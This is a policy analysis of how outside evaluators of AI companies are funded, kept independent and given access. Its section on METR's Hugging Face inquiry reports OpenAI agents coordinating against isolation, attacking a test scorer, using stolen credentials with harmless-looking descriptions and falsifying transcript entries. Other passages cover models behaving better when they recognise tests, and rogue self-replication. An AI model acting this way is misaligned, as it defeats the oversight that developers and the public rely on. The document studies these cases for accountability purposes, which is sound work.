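The free tokens that METR accepts from developers are another form of payment. In August 2026 METR published an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on having an OpenAI model read the agents' messages, and the model was from the same family as the agents. OpenAI therefore covered a large cost of an inquiry into its own conduct. METR's donors paid its staff, however, so the article goes slightly too far in concluding that the tool, the subject and the funder were all the same company.

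METR could have paid for the OpenAI credits itself, since they come to less than 0.6% of the $71 million it had just raised. A threat to withdraw them would therefore have had little force. The credits also probably cost OpenAI less than the list price. Paying for tokens would remove an obvious conflict of interest at a modest cost, at least for inquiries of this size.

METR also needs unreleased models and internal logs, which are not for sale, and OpenAI could have refused to share the messages. METR had no formal right to such things in its early years either. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, developers gave it some non-public access and credits during informal pilots, but it did not yet have the formal commitments it wanted.

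In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. This objection is strong if the evaluator is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker if its job is to inform the public, because removing a well-known evaluator would itself be news. That protection would require a contract that lets the evaluator say that it has lost access and why.

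An evaluator would owe a developer less gratitude for free access if the law required it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that developers whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An evaluator also depends less on any one developer when several support it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered AVERI credits, so AVERI could offend one of them and still have models to work with.

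### Insurers' contributions

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to support a research body modelled on the car insurers' institute. It would study systemic risk from AI and develop shared infrastructure and protocols to make agents safe, secure and reliable when many of them operate at once. No AI developer would pay for it, so none could punish it for a bad result by cancelling a contract.

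Its weak point would be that each insurer would be tempted to let the others pay. Suppose the body cost $20 million a year and 20 insurers shared the bill equally. An insurer that left would save $1 million, the research would shrink by 5%, and the insurer could still read whatever the body published. All 20 could reason the same way. Sharing results only with members would discourage this, but it would also withhold them from the companies and regulators that ought to act on them.

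Trout and colleagues make the problem harder by also advising insurers to exclude accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. The new research body would study this kind of loss, but an insurer that had excluded it would gain little from the research except the chance to sell the cover at a profit one day. That chance may persuade a large reinsurer with a long horizon, but it is a weaker motive than car insurers had, since they were already paying for crashes.

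Insurers' interest in safety also stops at the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion. An insurer-controlled body would therefore tend to study frequent, moderate losses more than the worst ones. Trout and colleagues want separate arrangements for the largest risks, possibly including a mutual insurer owned jointly by frontier developers, like the one that covers US nuclear plants. Its members would have a shared reason to fund research on disasters.

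AI insurers may find it easier to share data than insurers in older lines did. Trout and colleagues argue that the pricing advantage from private claims records will erode quickly because AI changes so fast. If they're right, an insurer gives up little by pooling last year's loss data, although the pooled data will also be less useful.

### A pooled levy and neutral assignment

A developer could pay for its assessment without choosing the assessor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would stand between the two. It would work in four steps:

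1. The government sets up the clearinghouse and gives it direct oversight of the firms that audit AI.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which support the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse decides which auditor assesses which developer.

A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a different one next year if the auditor reports that its safeguards don't work. Under this arrangement, the auditor's next job comes from the clearinghouse, which has no product to sell and some reason to prefer auditors who find real faults.

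The idea has been tried in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead had auditors assigned to some factories at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

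This experiment is the best evidence for Garcia and Siegel Singh's approach, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assigning auditors would achieve without the repeated measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Because two competent AI auditors could disagree in good faith, a dishonest one would be harder to catch.

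Neutral assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only four firms can assess a frontier model and three have ties to its developer, the clearinghouse can only assign the fourth. Helping new auditors start is therefore essential to the plan, though it will probably be the slowest part.

The opt-in fee may be a bigger problem. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and if five developers fund the scheme equally, the departure of any one would cut the budget by a fifth. Customers or insurers could discourage leaving by requiring an accredited audit. Without that pressure, a compulsory levy would be much safer, but it would need a law that the industry might resist. The precedent from the bond market is discouraging. After 2008, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to bond issuers, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator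 never created the board.

A privately run fund would be quicker to start. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a fund paid for by frontier AI companies and managed by an independent organisation. To qualify, assessors would have to show a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and good internal security. The fund would also approve a set of evaluation methods and update it as the technology changed. Independent management should reduce the antitrust problem that arises when competitors pool their money. But contributions would still be voluntary, so the companies could let the fund run out of money.

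### Government money

Public bodies already pay for some independent work. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Because that office also supervises developers under the EU's AI Act, a company that shows METR something embarrassing might worry that the office will see it, even if METR's confidentiality rules are sound.

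The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a larger institution, a federally funded research centre under the US Department of Commerce whose work would include measuring and evaluating AI models. Such a centre can pay more than an ordinary government office, so it can recruit from the same pool as industry, and it has no commercial interest in the results of its evaluations.

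It would face political pressure instead. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in a speech to the United Nations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Researchers whose budget depends on such an administration might hesitate to publish an alarming result. Garcia and Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They conclude that private auditors should do the technical work while Congress ensures that agencies can still oversee them. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so political pressure could still reach the auditors through whoever accredits and assigns them.

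METR's mix of British, European and private money protects it better against pressure from any one government. Small contracts also help because an organisation can afford to lose them.

### A standards body that developers would run

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers.

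The resemblance to FINRA may be slight. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the developers first wanted federal oversight. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies were going ahead without it. Without government backing, members of a body like FINRA could avoid its rules by resigning.

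The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of them appears to have announced a launch, a charter or a board, so outsiders cannot yet tell who would govern it. The important details are how many votes the founders would have, whether the body could publish a finding against a member, and whether that member could then stop paying.

Developers have a case for acting together. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each may skip precautions that all would accept as a common rule. Developers also know more about their systems than any agency does, and they can start before Congress agrees on a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards.

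Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". A test that costs $5 million is a nuisance to Google but might put a small competitor out of business, so the leading companies would gain from a standard that required it even if it made nobody safer.

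Ferguson worries that the rules will burden newcomers too much, but they could also be too lenient on the founders. Shared losses gave nuclear operators a reason to be strict with each other. Nothing reported about the new authority gives OpenAI a similar reason to care about a failure at Google, beyond the damage to the industry's reputation. Elon Musk suggested that developers test one another's models instead. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

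### Rules for people, boards and publication

An organisation that refuses every doubtful donation can still employ someone who owns shares in a company it is reviewing. Written conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address this, and they vary considerably between assessors.

| Body | What it takes from developers or their staff | Limits | How it handles or discloses conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
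| METR | Free model access and tokens | No payment for risk assessments, and no donations that frontier company employees make or direct | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | No fee that depends on the outcome, and no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation |
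| AVERI | Donations from non-executive employees, and offers of free credits | No donor supplies a majority of funding | Names its institutional donors |

Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, staff list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test can catch conflicts that a ban on owning shares would miss, such as a friendship or a recent job. Its flaw is that METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. If METR published the full write-ups, outsiders could judge for themselves.

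Bak-Coleman doubts that the field would pass a test of independence. He looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, the group wrote that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman finds that people move freely between developers, charities in the effective altruism movement and the evaluators that those charities fund. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

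The comparison fairly describes how things look, and he says explicitly that public trust is part of what he means by independence. It is less convincing as evidence of bias. Few people understand frontier models well, and most of them learned by working on one. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. Many people in the effective altruism movement also think AI is extremely dangerous, which could make them too harsh on developers. Bak-Coleman's map of who knows whom can't show which way their judgement leans.

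Evaluators may be biased more by the prospect of a job at a company they assess than by having worked there before. A former employee who has sold her shares has little to gain from a lenient assessment, while an evaluator who hopes to work there next year has a lot to gain. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would reduce this temptation, but it would also make it harder for the institutions to recruit.

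Social ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges praises the disclosure but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. That standard would disqualify some METR staff from work on Anthropic, and Gyges thinks it might disqualify so many that METR itself would have to withdraw. A small field in one part of California may not be able to meet accountants' standards yet, but it could at least apply them to whoever leads each assessment.

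Boards deserve the same scrutiny, because they appoint the chief executive and approve the rules. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, is also an AIUC employee who worked on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Better evaluations would help AIUC's business, so his two roles mostly align, but they would conflict if METR ever assessed AIUC's standard for AI agents. Bri Treece, an adviser to AVERI, works for Fathom, one of AVERI's donors. Neither tie is hidden, and the simple remedy is for the person to leave any discussion where their roles conflict.

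METR's president, Chris Painter, says that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public can't vote out its board. An organisation that regulates auditors could supply some of the missing accountability. Brundage would like AI to have an equivalent of the US board that inspects financial auditors, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI board would pay better than government, and it could fine bad auditors or take away their accreditation.

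Control over publication may matter more than any of these rules, since an honest finding does little good if it isn't published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that AI agents inside those companies would deliberately cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. This power is narrower than a veto over conclusions, but if a company removes the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion, readers have to take METR's word for it, and the company can dismiss the conclusion as unsupported.

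Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how to defeat a company's safeguards would help attackers. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see. The system covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers as well as secrets about models, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Keeping donors' names from the staff who assess companies could protect their judgement, but keeping the names from readers or cutting parts of a report without saying so would not. An assessor can protect a company's secrets and still mark each place where the company removed something, say roughly what kind of evidence it was, and state whether the conclusion depends on it.

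## How outsiders assess an AI company

Anyone can check online whether an AI company has published a safety policy. To find out whether the company follows it, an assessor needs internal records, interviews and sometimes permission to work in the company's offices. Assessors with more access can learn more, but they usually have to agree to more restrictions on what they publish.

### Grades from public evidence

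The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers, mostly on what they have made public. The institute produced the July 2026 edition in five steps:

1. It divided safety into six domains with 37 indicators between them. Ten indicators concern information sharing, nine current harms and six risk assessment. Safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and existential safety have four each. Existential safety is about whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.
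2. It gathered published evidence, such as research papers, benchmark results and model cards (the documents that developers release with a model), up to 3 June 2026.
3. It sent the companies a questionnaire about matters they rarely publish, such as protection for whistleblowers and testing by outsiders.
4. Seven AI researchers and governance experts read the evidence on each company, graded every domain from A to F and explained their grades in writing. They used an absolute standard, so all nine companies could have passed or failed, and they had discretion over how to weight the evidence.
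5. It averaged the reviewers' grades.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta was fourth, followed by the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

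The letter grades look more decisive than the scores behind them. Anthropic missed a B−, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04 points. If one of the seven reviewers had graded Anthropic one step higher in every domain, its average would have risen by about that much, and the headline that no company beat a C+ might have been false. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed about Anthropic. The gap between Anthropic and the three companies that failed is too large for one reviewer to have produced.

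The Index is most useful where the public record can settle a question. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally stop development if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the finding as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. The Index also recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind make clear who can halt a release.

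The Index is much less useful for judging a company that stays quiet. According to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire, and the three companies that failed were all among them. Those companies may have poor safety practices, or decent ones that they don't describe, and the grade would be low either way. Mistral told AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. That might excuse a low mark for safeguards that work only while the developer runs the model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework when Meta and others have.

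A good grade doesn't prove that a company does what it promises in its documents. OpenAI scored highest in the Index's risk assessment domain because it ran a broad set of tests and used outside testers. Less than six weeks after evidence collection for the Index ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's own tests. The reviewers had raised a related concern when they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before putting them into broad use. But they couldn't have learned from any public document how well OpenAI isolated its agents during a test.

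Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI grades only how well a company manages risk. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their practices, but doesn't measure the quality of those practices, so a company could score well by fully describing weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade combines disclosure and quality, so readers have to look at the grades for individual domains to see why a company got a C. None of the three provides much information about what a company has chosen not to disclose.

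### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's founding proposal, describes what an assessor could do with more access. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
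| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to deceive | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

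Suppose a developer claims that a filter stops its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor at the first level might test the filter on a model that the developer provides. At the second, the auditor might also read the filter's logs and interview engineers to find out whether the filter runs on every product. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to confirm that the company isn't secretly running a model without the filter. That could mean accounting for all of the company's computing power, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably without exposing the company's secrets.

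Honest companies need the second level too, because they can be wrong about themselves. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters) had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). An auditor who relied on Anthropic's statements during those months would have repeated the mistake.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels. This can include access to a model's internal workings, training methods, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Only some of the auditors might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it and expire when one of them stops being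 true. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

The paper argues for auditing the whole organisation to avoid what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Risk comes from the way digital systems, computing hardware and the company's decisions interact, and a model can do harm before any customer has used it. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the main model involved was one that OpenAI used only internally, so an auditor who tested every product on sale would have missed it.

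Widening the scope also makes the results less exact. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the paper, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each move from model to system to groups of agents adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor can repeat a test on one model a thousand times, but can observe only once how a company's leaders behave in a crisis. Audits of organisations will therefore depend more on judgement, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

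Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win business or influence from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, the evaluator Transluce and UL Solutions. This is a reason for caution about the claim that the market for audits should grow quickly. It matters less for the levels, because they would make it easier to catch an auditor that overstated what a shallow review had established.

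### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

Anthropic writes reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic published the first in October 2025, along with METR's review, as practice for obligations it expected to take on later. METR's task is narrower than a full audit because it starts from the company's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it.

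METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would deliberately act against people's interests with catastrophic results. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and other internal material. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model may have behaved better in some of Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate both the model's awareness of tests and the chance that it was hiding bad intentions in its written reasoning.

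METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from this source was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field.

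Both reviews therefore rest partly on events after the model's release. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it would not help assess the next model, which nobody outside the company would have used yet. It is also weaker evidence about rare or hidden failures than about frequent ones. If a model caused a serious incident once every two years on average, there would still be about a 94% chance of no such incident in its first six weeks.

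Anthropic revised its reports in response to both reviews. Each time, METR reviewed the original and the revised text, published the two reviews with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. Publishing both is a simple and effective protection because, if METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its errors in private and readers could not have known how well the company argued before an outsider checked its work.

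Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, in August. In it, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims that people didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to the list of METR publications, METR reviewed that chapter on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. By then METR had already published a summary of its pre-release tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The risk report covered February to July, so the reviews partly assessed models that Anthropic was already replacing.

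METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that none of the four participating companies removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR began its next major piece of work with a similar statement.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, did the work at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) four weeks later. METR took free credits from OpenAI but no fee.

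The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way can show what the attackers did, but it is little help in estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. The investigators described this limitation in drafts they gave OpenAI, which invited them back twice. By the last visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

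To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Agents had falsified entries in around 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was small.

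The inquiry's terms excluded much of what a customer or regulator would want to know. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the break-in had spread, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the inquiry, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI had been careless.

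Even within those limits, the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the models on the message board. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but admits that it might have missed such lies.

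The counts are fairly reliable, since the investigators could check them against the messages. The explanations of why agents acted as they did are less reliable, because an AI chose many of the examples and the investigators couldn't read enough of the surrounding text to verify each one. METR acknowledges these limits and is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

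OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut, and METR states at the top of the public report that no unmarked cut was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

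METR admits in a footnote that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. A ban on fees could not have removed this pressure, because METR would still need the company's permission next time.

OpenAI published its own report, which drew in part on METR's work, but METR didn't see it beforehand. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the inquiry, saying they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right,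 but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which makes it harder for assessors to learn about the company through interviews.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched a promise by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give outside evaluators employee-level access. By mid-November, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had signed several agreements that fell short of it.

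Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic said it would pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. That conflicts with an open letter from evaluators, which had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

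METR's arrangement is much closer to what Amodei described. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture.

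Two of these exclusions are easy to defend. The third could matter more, because a model's design can affect its risks. For example, a model would be harder to monitor if a new design let it do most of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. METR might still learn of such a design from other evidence, such as the records it can see of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi collected the terms and the reactions to them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the main arrangements at both companies.

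| Evaluator | Task | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Spend four months, with a team of six, on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
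| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR has also agreed with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR project, on OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents, still depended on agreement about its scope.

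These projects are useful, and Apollo's is unusually well defined. It tests four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests can't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. But thezvi is right that the agreements don't give evaluators employee-level access. The agreements are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the part of an audit a company has the most reason to avoid. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

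OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans a second project with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027. It also says the agreements fulfil the voluntary accord that it and other companies signed at the White House in September. That may well be true, since the accord calls only for work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", though Altman had promised more than that.

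Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic can tell METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its inspectors.

METR's tests of the two companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, which found weaknesses at both, took three weeks each.

### Secrecy, refusals and disputes

A source told Reuters that the hardest disputes over secrecy involve information that is both valuable to competitors and relevant to a model's risks. In such cases an assessor can see the information only by signing a nondisclosure agreement, which then prevents it from explaining some of what it learned to readers.

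A redaction statement like METR's makes the second choice more acceptable, but it covers only material that the assessor saw before the company removed it, not records that the company never handed over. In the Hugging Face inquiry, a redaction statement made after the first visit could have been accurate even though the investigators had fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they would eventually read. Assessors therefore need to report separately on what they asked for and didn't get. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers accept such reporting, along with private interviews and prompt publication.

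Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. It also lets OpenAI block an accurate but embarrassing account by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so the public would at least learn that a question remains open.

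Some conflicts over secrecy have technical solutions. An evaluator may want to hide its questions from the developer, since a company that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for government tests. Hiding prompts would help much less with an inquiry into a company's decisions, where the assessor has to read documents and talk to people.

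When a company refuses all access, an assessor can decline to reach a conclusion, or publish one with a lower level of assurance and explain why. The Future of Life Institute goes further and in effect counts a company's silence against it. This is harsh on a company whose practices are good but private, though it could fix this by answering the questionnaire.

When findings are disputed, Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a fixed opportunity to correct factual errors, without any influence over the conclusions. They also want boards, executives and sometimes regulators to receive the full report, even when the public gets a shortened one. A director who has read the full report can ask why the company cut a passage and has the authority to insist on an answer.

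## How dangerous capabilities are tested

METR relied partly on its own tests of what AI models can do when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Such tests start from a threat model, an account of who or what would cause a harm and by what steps. METR considered two threat models when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025. In one, AI automates AI research, and models improve faster than people can check them. In the other, which METR calls rogue replication, a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there.

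Evaluators can't safely let a model attempt the harm itself, so they test for an ability that the harm would require. To automate AI research, for example, a model would have to finish long programming projects without help. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete programming tasks that take people 162 minutes about half the time, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. This was in line with the existing trend, and METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

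| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | AI automates AI research | The harm may come by a route nobody considered |
| Required capability | Finishing long programming projects alone | A model may do harm without it, for example by making human researchers much faster |
| Tasks | Self-contained tasks that a computer can score | Real work is less tidy |
| Human baseline | Times of skilled contractors | People who know the project may be many times faster |
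| Score | Length of task the model completes half the time | The model may cheat, hold back or find every task easy |
| Inference about risk | The model can't yet automate AI research | The score alone may not support the conclusion |

This kind of reasoning is better at ruling a harm out than at predicting it. If a model can't do something the harm requires, even with good tools and many attempts, the harm is unlikely. If it can, whether the harm occurs still depends on everything else in the threat model.

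### Timing people and models

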